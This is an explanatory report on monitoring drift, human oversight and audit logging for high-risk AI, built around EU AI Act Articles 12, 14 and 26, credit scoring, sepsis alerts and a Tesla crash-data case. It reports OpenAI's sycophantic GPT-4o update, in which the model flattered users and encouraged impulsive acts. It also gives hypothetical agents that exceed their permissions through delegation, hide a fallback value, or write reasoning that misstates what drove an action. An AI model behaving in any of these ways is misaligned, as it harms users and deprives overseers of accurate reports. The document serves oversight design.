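Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act will apply to credit-scoring systems from 2 December 2027, except where relief applies to systems already in use. The current wording of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them into the system or identifies them for the deployer to carry out.

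The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
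- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Article 14 sets no minimum override rate. A provider could satisfy it with clear screens, good warnings and a working override button, and the lender's officers could still approve 99 of every 100 recommendations.

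The original wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Paragraph 5 adds three duties. Deployers must always monitor the system on the basis of its instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they have reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

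The middle duty matters most for drift because it applies before anyone has proved harm. "Reason to consider" and "may" set a low bar, but the paragraph gives no numerical threshold, and a PSI above 0.2 does not automatically meet the bar. The paragraph also mentions no lighter responses, so sampling and extra review belong to the period before the deployer has reason to suspect such a risk. After that point, a deployer that only samples more cases would, on the wording, be in breach.

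If the lender is a financial institution subject to EU financial-services rules on internal governance, it fulfils "the monitoring obligation" by complying with those rules. This appears to replace only monitoring and leave the duties to notify and suspend in place, but the subparagraph containing the obligation includes all three duties, so a lender could argue for a wider reading. The Commission may settle the point in the guidelines that the 2026 amending regulation directs it to issue on applying both articles.

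### False alarms

Suppose the lender runs 40 tests every night on its inputs, estimates, overrides and review times, and each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of a night with no false alarms is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. The lender would therefore get at least one false alarm on 33% of nights, or about 120 nights a year. Some nights would have more than one, so the yearly total would be about 146 false alarms. If the lender also had four real changes in the year and caught them all, about 97% of its alarms would still be false.

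The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 1% a day means allowing each of the 40 tests an error rate of 0.025%. False alarms then occur on about four days a year. The correction also slows detection, because a measurement must move further from its usual value before it triggers an alarm.

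How long the lender waits depends on the size of the shift. Suppose a daily measurement follows a bell-shaped distribution, each day is independent of the last, and the test looks for a rise. The table shows the average wait after the measurement's typical value rises by one or two standard deviations (the usual measure of daily variation).

| Rule for each of 40 tests | Quiet periods with a false alarm | Average wait, large shift | Average wait, small shift |
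|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, every night | 121 days a year | 3 days | 11 days |
| 0.025%, every night | 4 days a year | 14 days | 153 days |
| 0.025%, on weekly averages | 1 week in about two years | 7 days | 35 days |

The correction lengthens the wait to detect a small shift from 11 days to five months. Weekly averages recover much of the loss because daily noise partly cancels out while a lasting shift does not. They are slow only for sudden, very large faults, which a strict nightly test would catch at once, so the lender has good reason to run both. Weekly averages help less if noise carries over from one day to the next, as it might during a holiday week.

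The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among those raised. It ranks the night's results from most to least surprising and relaxes the standard further down the list. With a 1% limit and 40 tests, the standard is 0.025% for the first result, the same as Bonferroni's, and 0.25% for the tenth. If a real change moves ten measurements together, the procedure is more likely than Bonferroni to flag them all. On a night with no real change, it raises no more false alarms than Bonferroni if the tests are independent.

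Real tests are rarely independent. Income, debt-to-income ratio and estimated default probability tend to move together, so false alarms cluster on fewer days than the formula predicts. The best way to find the actual rate is to replay old data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a study of 186,266 retinal photographs, recommends trying its methods on past shifts in a deployed system before using them live. The lender could rerun its 40 tests on last year's applications and count how many alarms each rule would have sent to the deputy.

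### How far apart to place checks

An alert depends on a measurement crossing a line. When an AI agent carries out a long task, an organisation can also schedule a check after a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues derive the longest acceptable gap from the reliability of a single step, such as one round of editing and testing code. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least p, given that all the steps before it were correct. The probability that L steps in a row are all correct is then at least p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. If the organisation wants this to be at least a target τ, it needs

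p^L ≥ τ

Taking logarithms gives L × ln p ≥ ln τ. Because p is below 1, ln p is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

L ≤ ln τ / ln p

The longest gap is the largest whole number that satisfies this. For p = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, the ratio is 13.5, so the organisation must check at least every 13 steps. The probability that all 13 steps are correct is at least 0.513, but for 14 steps this lower bound drops to 0.488.

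A target of 0.5 is lax because it allows an almost even chance of an error before each check. Raising the target to 0.9 cuts the gap between checks to two steps. With a more reliable agent, at p = 0.99, the 0.5 target allows a gap of 68 steps.

The derivation assumes that every stretch starts from a correct state, that p holds across every history the agent might encounter, and that a run of correct steps is enough for success. The steps don't need to be independent, because p is already conditional on the earlier steps being correct. The resulting bound is cautious, since an agent may notice and repair its own mistakes later. The definition of a correct step must cover irreversible consequences, and Li and colleagues separately call for a check before any serious irreversible action, however few steps have passed.

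Drift undermines the assumption about p. If an organisation schedules checks 13 steps apart at approval and the agent's reliability then slips from 0.95 to 0.90, the guaranteed chance of an error-free stretch between checks falls from 51% to 25%. Meeting the same target would then require a check every six steps. A schedule of checks therefore needs its own baseline and review date.

The formula for the gap also leaves out how good the checks are. Li and colleagues add this with q, the probability that a check finds and corrects an existing error. For k checks, the chance that at least one leaves an error in place is at most

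1 − [p^L + (1 − p^L) × q]^k

A 100-step task with a check every 13 steps has eight checks, counting one at the end. The bound is 3.8% if each check corrects 99% of errors, and 72% if each corrects 70%. Both figures assume that checkers never introduce errors into correct work.

That assumption is doubtful for human checkers, who sometimes change correct outputs to wrong ones. The pooled analysis of 106 experiments that Li and colleagues cite does not separate reviewers who deferred to bad advice from those who rejected good advice, so it gives no value of q or rate of deference for any particular office.

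An organisation can measure both kinds of mistake. The lender could add 50 test files with wrong recommendations to the officers' queue, along with some files with correct recommendations, while ensuring that no real applicant is affected. If the officers catch 35 of the 50 errors, the estimate of q is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The files with correct recommendations would show how often officers override good advice.

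Gaube and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that people are poor at monitoring passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI output quickly. The lender's officers now have more files to get through, so lowering their daily quota may help more than reminding them about automation bias. Li and colleagues add that operators who lack the evidence, time or power to intervene may receive a disproportionate share of the blame.

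### Michigan's sepsis alerts, 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial program that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The pause came between three and four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 hospitalisation.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports against the volume of alerts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They used the model's scores from November 2019 to April 2020 at four health systems, including Michigan's. They applied the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives the daily totals for all 24 hospitals, with each hospital's figures aligned to its first COVID-19 case.

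| Week | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. One week after the first case, a monitor of total alerts would have shown nothing unusual, because the count of 911 was within the range of the previous two months. But the share of patients with an alert was already higher than in any of those weeks. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients on the wards. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients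 fell, the share would have reached 14%, so the fall in patients accounts for a little under half of the rise to 21%.

These figures support the nurses' complaint about volume, but they do not measure alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts because they receive too many. Measuring it would require data on how quickly and how often staff acted on each alert. Wong and colleagues suggest that a shift in the patient data may have caused the increase, but they did not test whether the model had become less accurate, and sicker patients may have warranted more alerts. They add that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital, and that many hospital routines for sepsis assume a bacterial infection, whereas COVID-19 is viral.

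The university therefore acted on staff reports without first establishing whether the model was wrong. A pause is easy to reverse, so it is easier to justify on incomplete evidence. But it also stops any correct warnings, and the study gives no way to weigh that loss against the relief to staff.

Later work suggests that the model had difficulties besides the pandemic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, in outside tests, the first version's probability of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The first version used fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, while the second, released in November 2022, is trained on local data.

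*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found scores from 0.82 to 0.92. Most of the alert burden remained, because the model still raised many alerts and only a low share were correct. Even a good model can have this problem when the condition is rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model flags 16 of them along with 10% of the other 980, only 16 of its 114 alerts are correct. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally, plan for false alarms and find ways to silence some alerts.

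### OpenAI's sycophancy update, 2025

OpenAI faced the opposite situation in April 2025, when its measurements looked good but some of its staff had doubts. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

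OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update before release. Staff ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, safety tests and hands-on trials by experts, and then gave the update to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

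Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a launch. The testers' unease was therefore a drift signal with no threshold or agreed response, and OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures instead.

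Those figures were probably less independent than they looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial with users also relied partly on such ratings. A model that has learned to please users will tend to get good ratings from them, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing this fault. The testers' impressions came from a different source, which was a reason to give them more weight.

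OpenAI used two of the graded responses in quick succession after the release. It monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Rolling back worked because the update had caused the problem and the earlier version was still available. Michigan did not have this option because its patients had changed.

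Michigan stopped a system after complaints from the people who had to work with it, while OpenAI released one despite its testers' doubts. The burden of proof may partly explain the difference. Nurses were already dealing with the extra alerts, whereas the testers had to argue against a launch based only on an impression. OpenAI later called its decision wrong and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. Its account is unusually frank for a company reporting on itself, but it omits who approved the launch and how many testers objected, so an outsider cannot judge how strong the warning was.

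## What the record must contain

An outsider can judge a warning later only if the organisation recorded enough about it at the time. EU law will require high-risk AI systems to produce automatic logs, but for most of these systems it does not specify what a log entry must contain. Lawmakers have left that to technical standards, which are still unfinished, and to the companies that build and use the systems.

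### Article 12 and its one list of fields

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. They must capture events relevant for:

- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk or to a substantial modification of it;
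- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

Each of these purposes requires different entries. If the lender's collections department starts using the default estimates to rank late payers, a log can show this only if every entry records which department or program requested the estimate. A software company that supplies the model needs the model version and the distribution of estimates. The lender needs its officers' decisions, which the supplier's software receives only if someone sends them back.

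Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which typically identify people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Their logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Even these fields would be of limited use to someone investigating drift. The minimum requires input data only when a search produces a match. If a new camera made the system miss more of the people on a watchlist, the log would show fewer matches but none of the missed faces. The minimum also omits the software version and the similarity score at which the system reports a match, so someone reading the log later could not tell whether matches fell because different people walked past, the camera changed or a setting changed.

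For every other high-risk system, including credit scoring, Article 12 names no fields to log, and it does not mention baselines, thresholds, alerts or reasons. Solozobov says it requires tamper-resistant logs, but its text does not say so. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues argue that the Act gives providers detailed obligations but limited guidance on how to meet them in practice. The team, which includes staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned Articles 9 to 15 into a list of questions for companies that build recruitment systems. They add that a company building on another firm's general-purpose model may not be able to get the technical information it needs to show compliance. Such a company's log might identify the model only by its public name, and a hosted model can change while its name stays the same.

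### Two unfinished standards

Standards bodies are writing two documents to fill the gap. ISO/IEC 24970, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers AI system logging in general. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the split as deliberate, with the international standard supplying the technical specification and the European one connecting it to the Act.

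ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, states that a log entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for whatever produced the entry, an event-type code, the data itself and a severity level. The draft groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Model drift has its own heading under automated monitoring, beside unwanted bias and inputs from outside the system's domain.

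The logged fields suit drift less well than the triggers do. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause summary from a German electrical engineering association, lists error codes, messages and severity, the failed operation, and any retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. An engineer investigating a crash would want all of this, but when the lender's override rate falls, no operation has failed and there is no error code. The summary doesn't mention a baseline, sample size or threshold.

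Both drafts allow the list of logged events to vary between systems. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the organisation selects events according to risk and must explain and justify its criteria in its technical documentation. According to the draft's introduction, developers often cannot know what is important to log until a system is running, and the answer can change. The European draft accordingly has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. This flexibility is sensible, but it can make drift harder to detect. If the lender waits until September to start recording how long officers keep files open, it will have no January figure for comparison. A few measures of human review are therefore worth logging from the first day, even before anyone has a reason to look at them.

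The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. If the lender's deputy head of model risk fails to acknowledge a warning by the end of the next working day, ordinary software would record nothing. Under this definition, the missed acknowledgement is an event, and the software can record it when the deadline passes.

CEN's definition of traceability is less helpful. In the context of Article 12, it means being able to reconstruct, from automatic logs, enough of how the system functioned to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender's model would pass on both counts in December, even though human checking has nearly disappeared, because neither the version nor the purpose has changed.

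Neither document is yet a safe basis for compliance. In early June 2026, Smith reported that 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was at public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment. Evidence since then on whether 24970 has been published is mixed. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), cites it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests publication, but labels the German version a final draft. An undated entry in a European repository, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, still lists the international text as a final draft.

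ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing from Serbia's standards institute, gives 27 July 2026 as the end of the enquiry on prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard for deciding what an AI system should log. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before Article 12 applies to credit scoring. Providers who follow it will gain a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it. Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, reports that the British standards body published EN 18286, on providers' quality-management systems, in July, so providers can already buy a finished standard for organising their compliance work.

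### A short compulsory list for automated driving

Vehicle regulators chose a fixed list. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires each equipped car to carry a recorder known as a data storage system for automated driving. Its original list covers:

- activation of the system;
- deactivation, and whether the driver used the switch, steering, accelerator or brake;
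- a demand that the driver take over, and its cause;
- reduction or suppression of the driver's input;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- a trigger for the separate crash-data recorder;
- a detected collision;
- a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop because the driver has not responded;
- a severe failure of the lane-keeping system, or a failure of the vehicle.

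Each entry holds the type of event, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to the second. The recorder must also make the relevant software version available. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first.

Such a small record works because its designers knew in advance what investigators would ask. After a collision, police and insurers want to know whether the driver or the car was in control, and every manufacturer's recorder has to use the same categories. The record leaves out what the sensors detected, so it cannot show whether the car was right to brake.

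A car's record could also reveal some drift, although that is not its main purpose. If takeover demands per vehicle doubled after a software update, a manufacturer with access to many cars' records could see the change by counting entries. A lending regulator could write a similar minimum list: a new model version, a changed threshold, an alert, whether anyone acknowledged it, an override, a restriction and a suspension. These entries would fall far short of fully explaining any refusal, but they would give investigators the same starting point at every lender.

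### One complete entry

If the lender had prepared for the August alert, it would have kept a fuller record. Suppose officers handled 2,000 recommendations in the 30 days before the alert and overrode 98.

| Field | August entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 August, 02:10 UTC, covering 13 July to 11 August | Had the warning appeared before the lender decided a particular application? |
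| System and model version | Loan scoring 3.2, model of 9 January, officers' screen 5.1 | Did a software update cause the change? |
| Input reference | Stored list of the 2,000 application numbers | Whom did this affect, and can anyone recheck the figure? |
| Output | 1,300 recommendations to approve, 700 to refuse | Did the officers change, or did the model give them less to dispute? |
| Baseline identifier | January test report, version 2: 60 overrides in 500 files | How far had behaviour moved from what the committee approved? |
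| Metric | Share of recommendations that officers overrode: 4.9% | Did the lender calculate other months' figures in the same way? |
| Sample size | 2,000 | Could chance explain the fall? |
| Threshold | Below 5%, set by the risk committee on 20 January | Was a response due, or had someone moved the line? |
| Alert | Number 0812, second-highest of four grades, sent at 02:11 | Did a warning go out, and how serious did it appear? |
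| Recipient | Deputy head of model risk, who acknowledged it at 09:40 | Who knew, and from when? |
| Action | Keep the model in use; two underwriters reassess 200 files blind | What did the lender do? |
| Reason | A blind sample can show within two weeks whether officers have stopped checking, and the lender can reopen refusals | Was the choice reasonable on what she knew that day? |
| Result | 26 August: underwriters disagreed with the model on 23 of 200 files; second reviews start on 1 September | Was the concern justified, and did anyone follow it up? |

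Without the sample size, a reader can't tell whether an override rate of 4.9% differs from 12% by chance. The rate could come from two overrides in 41 files or 98 in 2,000. If officers were still overriding 12% of recommendations, a sample of 41 files would contain two or fewer overrides about one time in nine, so a reader could dismiss the alert as noise. With 98 overrides in 2,000 files, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference.

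The baseline identifier helps reveal a slow decline that month-to-month comparisons miss, because it links the August figure to the January report rather than to July's rate.

Nobody can complete this entry all at once. The software can fill in most of the fields at 02:11, the deputy supplies the action and reason later that day, and the result arrives two weeks afterwards. If she added the result to the original entry, a later reader could not be sure that she hadn't also revised the reason. Solozobov's format therefore closes each record when the software writes it and puts later information in new records that refer to the old one. The lender would then have three entries under alert number 0812, each with its own time. If no result arrived by the due date, the software would add an entry recording that it was missing.

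The alert entry also depends on 2,000 smaller ones, and how much they show about the officers depends on how the lender labels the final decision. In Solozobov's format, an override of a model's decision must include the model's original output, the new output, the time, the person and a reason. If the officer agrees with the model, the format requires a name and a reason only when the lender labels the final decision as human. The lender could use either label, since the model recommends and the officer decides. Under the model label, the 99 agreements in every 100 December files could be anonymous. Disagreeing would also take more typing than agreeing, which is a poor incentive when the override rate is already falling.

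### Joining separate logs

The lender's records are hard to join because an entry covers something different in each. The model software writes a line for every request, including repeats after a network fault. The rule engine writes a line for every rule, and the infrastructure tools write one for every call between programs. The committee's minutes cover thousands of applications in a paragraph. One applicant can therefore have two estimates, five rule results and no individual mention in the minutes.

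Matching the technical records by time can attach an estimate to the wrong applicant. Suppose the model scores an application every two seconds and its clock is three seconds ahead of the rule engine's. Pairing each estimate with the nearest rule result would then mismatch them. The ISO/IEC draft says timestamps should be as accurate and precise as the event requires. Accurate timestamps reduce such errors but cannot distinguish two applications that arrive at the same time.

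A shared decision identifier removes the need to guess which log entries belong to the same decision. The lender's software creates a unique number when an application arrives and passes it to every program that handles the application. Each program writes the number in its own log. One search then returns the credit history, the value filled in for missing income, the estimate, the rules and the officer's decision. Solozobov's format also lets a record list the identifiers of earlier decisions that fed into the current one and how the later system used them, for example as an input or a constraint.

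The identifier connects only what the programs recorded, and it is lost wherever a program fails to pass it on. Solozobov reports this limit in a format for tracing chains of algorithms in military command software. The format works only if every algorithm uses the same messaging system. The lender has the same problem with its credit agency, because it cannot make the agency log the lender's identifier. It can still store the agency's reference number with its copy of the reply.

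Alerts and approvals need another kind of key because they concern the system rather than one applicant. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a short core record that any program or person can write. It contains:

- an event identifier, the time and the type of event;
- the system and the actor;
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, meaning a particular installation in use;
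- a free-form field for details;
- two codes that tie the entry to the one before it so that later changes show, and an optional signature.

Technical events and human decisions go into the same sequence. Monitoring software can write a "DriftDetected" event, and a manager can write an "Approval" or a "RiskWaiver", which permits an exception to a normal control. The entry for each human decision must include its owner, reason, scope and any conditions. If the lender also stores the deployment identifier with every application, an analyst can find which alerts were open on the day of a refusal.

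Ojewale and colleagues give the example of an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. In many organisations, they argue, the evidence would be scattered over experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails. With a common trail, investigators could filter by deployment and see which version was running, which instructions it had and who had approved its release. They would still have to interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice, because the trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. For example, it could show that a new screen layout appeared on 1 August and that overrides fell on 12 August, but not whether the two were connected.

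The core record has no separate fields for the baseline, metric, sample size or threshold. They would go into the free-form details, where each team could name them differently or leave them out. Ojewale and colleagues allow for sector "profiles" that make extra fields compulsory or require a drift check at fixed intervals. A lending profile could fix the problem by making these four fields compulsory. They built a small working version in Python but tried the idea on imaginary cases, so its value in a real investigation is unknown.

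Keeping every field for every decision can be expensive. Solozobov proposes minimal records for all events, more detail for those that cross a threshold, and full records for high-stakes decisions. This suits an inquiry into one disputed case, but it can prevent a study of drift. If the lender keeps full inputs only for applications near the 10% line, nobody can later recalculate how the whole applicant population changed. A random sample of full records solves this at moderate cost. Keeping one in five of the 2,000 monthly applications would provide 400 a month, the minimum that Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend for comparing distributions. The sample would have to contain usable values, but Solozobov's default for personal data is a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the value. An analyst can use a hash to confirm that an applicant's stated income matches the original, but cannot sort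 hashes into income bands.

### Agents that act

An AI agent takes actions as well as returning estimates, so its record must cover what it did and what it was allowed to do. Suppose the lender introduces an agent that estimates the monthly income of self-employed applicants. The agent retrieves tax records, sends the invoices to a second agent and proposes a figure. An officer approves the figure before it goes into the scoring model.

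| What to record | Example for one application | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Requested tax records for two years and received one | Did the agent have the evidence its answer relied on? |
| Permission | Read-only access to tax records, granted by the head of lending on 3 June | Who allowed this, and did the agent stay within it? |
| Delegation | Sent 14 invoices with instructions to the second agent, which returned €3,100 a month | Which agent made the mistake? |
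| Approval | An officer accepted €3,100 after seeing a summary but not the invoices | What exactly did the officer agree to? |

The record of a tool call must contain the exact request, the exact response and a reliable identifier for whatever answered. In Li and colleagues' example, a log that stored only an alias could not show which service the coding agent had changed.

The record must also include refused attempts. Solozobov describes Faramesh, a control system that checks an agent's action before it takes effect and records one of three outcomes: permit, deny, or defer until a human approves. Each record also includes the version of the policy that applied. If an agent starts trying to open customers' bank accounts and is refused every time, its behaviour has changed, but a list of completed actions would not show the change. The rate of refusals is therefore a useful drift signal,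 as are the number of tool calls per task and the time officers take to approve. The lender can compare all three with the agent's approval tests if it logged the same measures during those tests.

The record should have a separate entry for the permissions an agent holds, because a log of actions shows only the permissions it used. If an engineer gives the agent write access in July to fix a fault and forgets to remove it, nothing may look unusual until the agent alters a tax record in October. Delegation can also hide wider access, since an agent can ask a second agent with more permissions to do what it could not do directly. The record should therefore include both agents' permissions and attach the original decision identifier to the second agent's actions.

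The hand-over should also specify what happens if the second agent fails. Solozobov's format has a field for this, with options that include stopping, retrying and continuing with reduced service. If the second agent times out and the first substitutes an average income, the officer may see €3,100 with no sign that the invoices went unread.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text can help an investigator decide where to look, but as model output it may not faithfully show what caused the action. An agent might write that the invoices support €3,100 when the figure came from an example left in its instructions. The lender could check by removing the example and running the case again several times. If the figure changed, the written explanation was at best incomplete. Faramesh leaves reasoning out of its records. It can establish that the rules permitted an action,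 but not that the action was a sensible way to do what the user wanted. An organisation that stores the reasoning should label it as the model's text and keep it apart from the record of actions.

### Intent and changed meanings

All of these fields contain either things software can count or things someone enters at a set point. The Futurium post disputes this emphasis, arguing that the earliest signs of drift appear in meetings and justifications. One of its six kinds of drift is semantic drift, in which people keep using a key term but no longer share its meaning.

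The lender could have this problem with the word "reviewed". In January, it means that an officer read the applicant's documents and compared them with the estimate. By December, officers use it for any file they have opened. Staff can still tell the risk committee that they reviewed all applications, which is true in the officers' sense, but the committee assumes the January meaning. The log has no field that shows when the meaning changed.

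The post therefore proposes an external framework that uses what staff already write and say to record the intent behind a system, the limits on its use and the reasons for decisions. It would not need continuous monitoring or full access to the model. Supervisors could examine the record when they had cause, without the organisation revealing sensitive technical details, and the organisation could use it to recall why it made earlier choices. The post suggests trying this in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. Keeping the record would probably cost little compared with storing data on every decision, and it would include some information that telemetry doesn't capture, such as an objection raised in a meeting.

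In a reply on Futurium dated 6 March 2026, Jeremy Ruiz accepts the value of such a record but argues that it can stop matching practice. Teams automate steps, adopt AI tools without permission and adjust their routines informally, while the governance documents stay coherent but describe a process that no longer exists. Ruiz wants a stable statement of intent and a way to observe over time whether daily work still matches it. At the lender, the statement would be that officers check each recommendation, and the log would show that they now override 1% of them.

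Nobody has tested either view, and the reply contains no more data than the post. A fair test would give one group of readers the minutes and emails of organisations with a known failure, and another group the monitoring data from the same organisations. Neither group would know what went wrong or when. Both would also need material from organisations where nothing failed, because people looking for early signs of trouble can find them in almost any set of minutes.

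## Who records, who holds and who may read

A regulator cannot use minutes or measurements that it cannot obtain. In August, the lender's model team produced the log, stored it, decided who could read it, and had the power to delete it. The lender could assign these four roles to different people.

### Four roles

| Role | At the lender in August | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the record | The model software and the officers' screens | The software leaves out an event or stops writing |
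| Storing it | The model team | The team loses the record or cannot find it |
| Reading it | The model team and anyone it gives access | A regulator has to ask the people it is investigating |
| Deleting it | Any engineer with an administrator's account | The evidence disappears before anyone asks for it |

Giving someone one permission often gives them others. For example, an engineer who needs an administrator's account to repair the database can usually read and erase everything in it. People can also delete records in less obvious ways, such as shortening the storage period in a settings menu or letting a cloud subscription lapse.

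The lender can move storage, reading and deletion outside the model team, but not all of the recording, because only the system and its users can report what they did. An outside holder may therefore accurately preserve a log that was already incomplete when it arrived.

Someone must also be able to delete records. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police need authorisation to use AI to identify a suspect from recorded footage. If a judge or other authority refuses it, the police must delete the personal data linked to that use. A store that nobody could erase would break this rule. People whose conduct the record may expose should not hold the power to delete it.

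### Benavides v. Tesla

In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the company that held the crucial data said it did not have them. A police force had kept another copy but could not read it.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while he bent to look for his phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

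After a crash, a Tesla's computer packs its camera and system data into a file, which the company calls a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car did this immediately. The servers sent back an automatic confirmation, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as is standard practice.

About two months later David Riso, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later said under oath that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*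 (2025) quotes Riso's trial testimony that a Tesla lawyer had told him he did not need a subpoena and had dictated what his letter should request.

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes their requests and Tesla's answers. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic data. It said it had searched its index for the identifiers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

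The plaintiffs were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot when, in August 2024, they obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which still had them after more than five years. That October, a self-described hacker working for the plaintiffs opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

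In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' request to enter judgment against Tesla as a penalty. She found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy them, but she called its failure to find them negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. But a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the central copy, Thadani and Siddiqui report. Electrek accuses Tesla of a deliberate cover-up, which goes well beyond what the court found.

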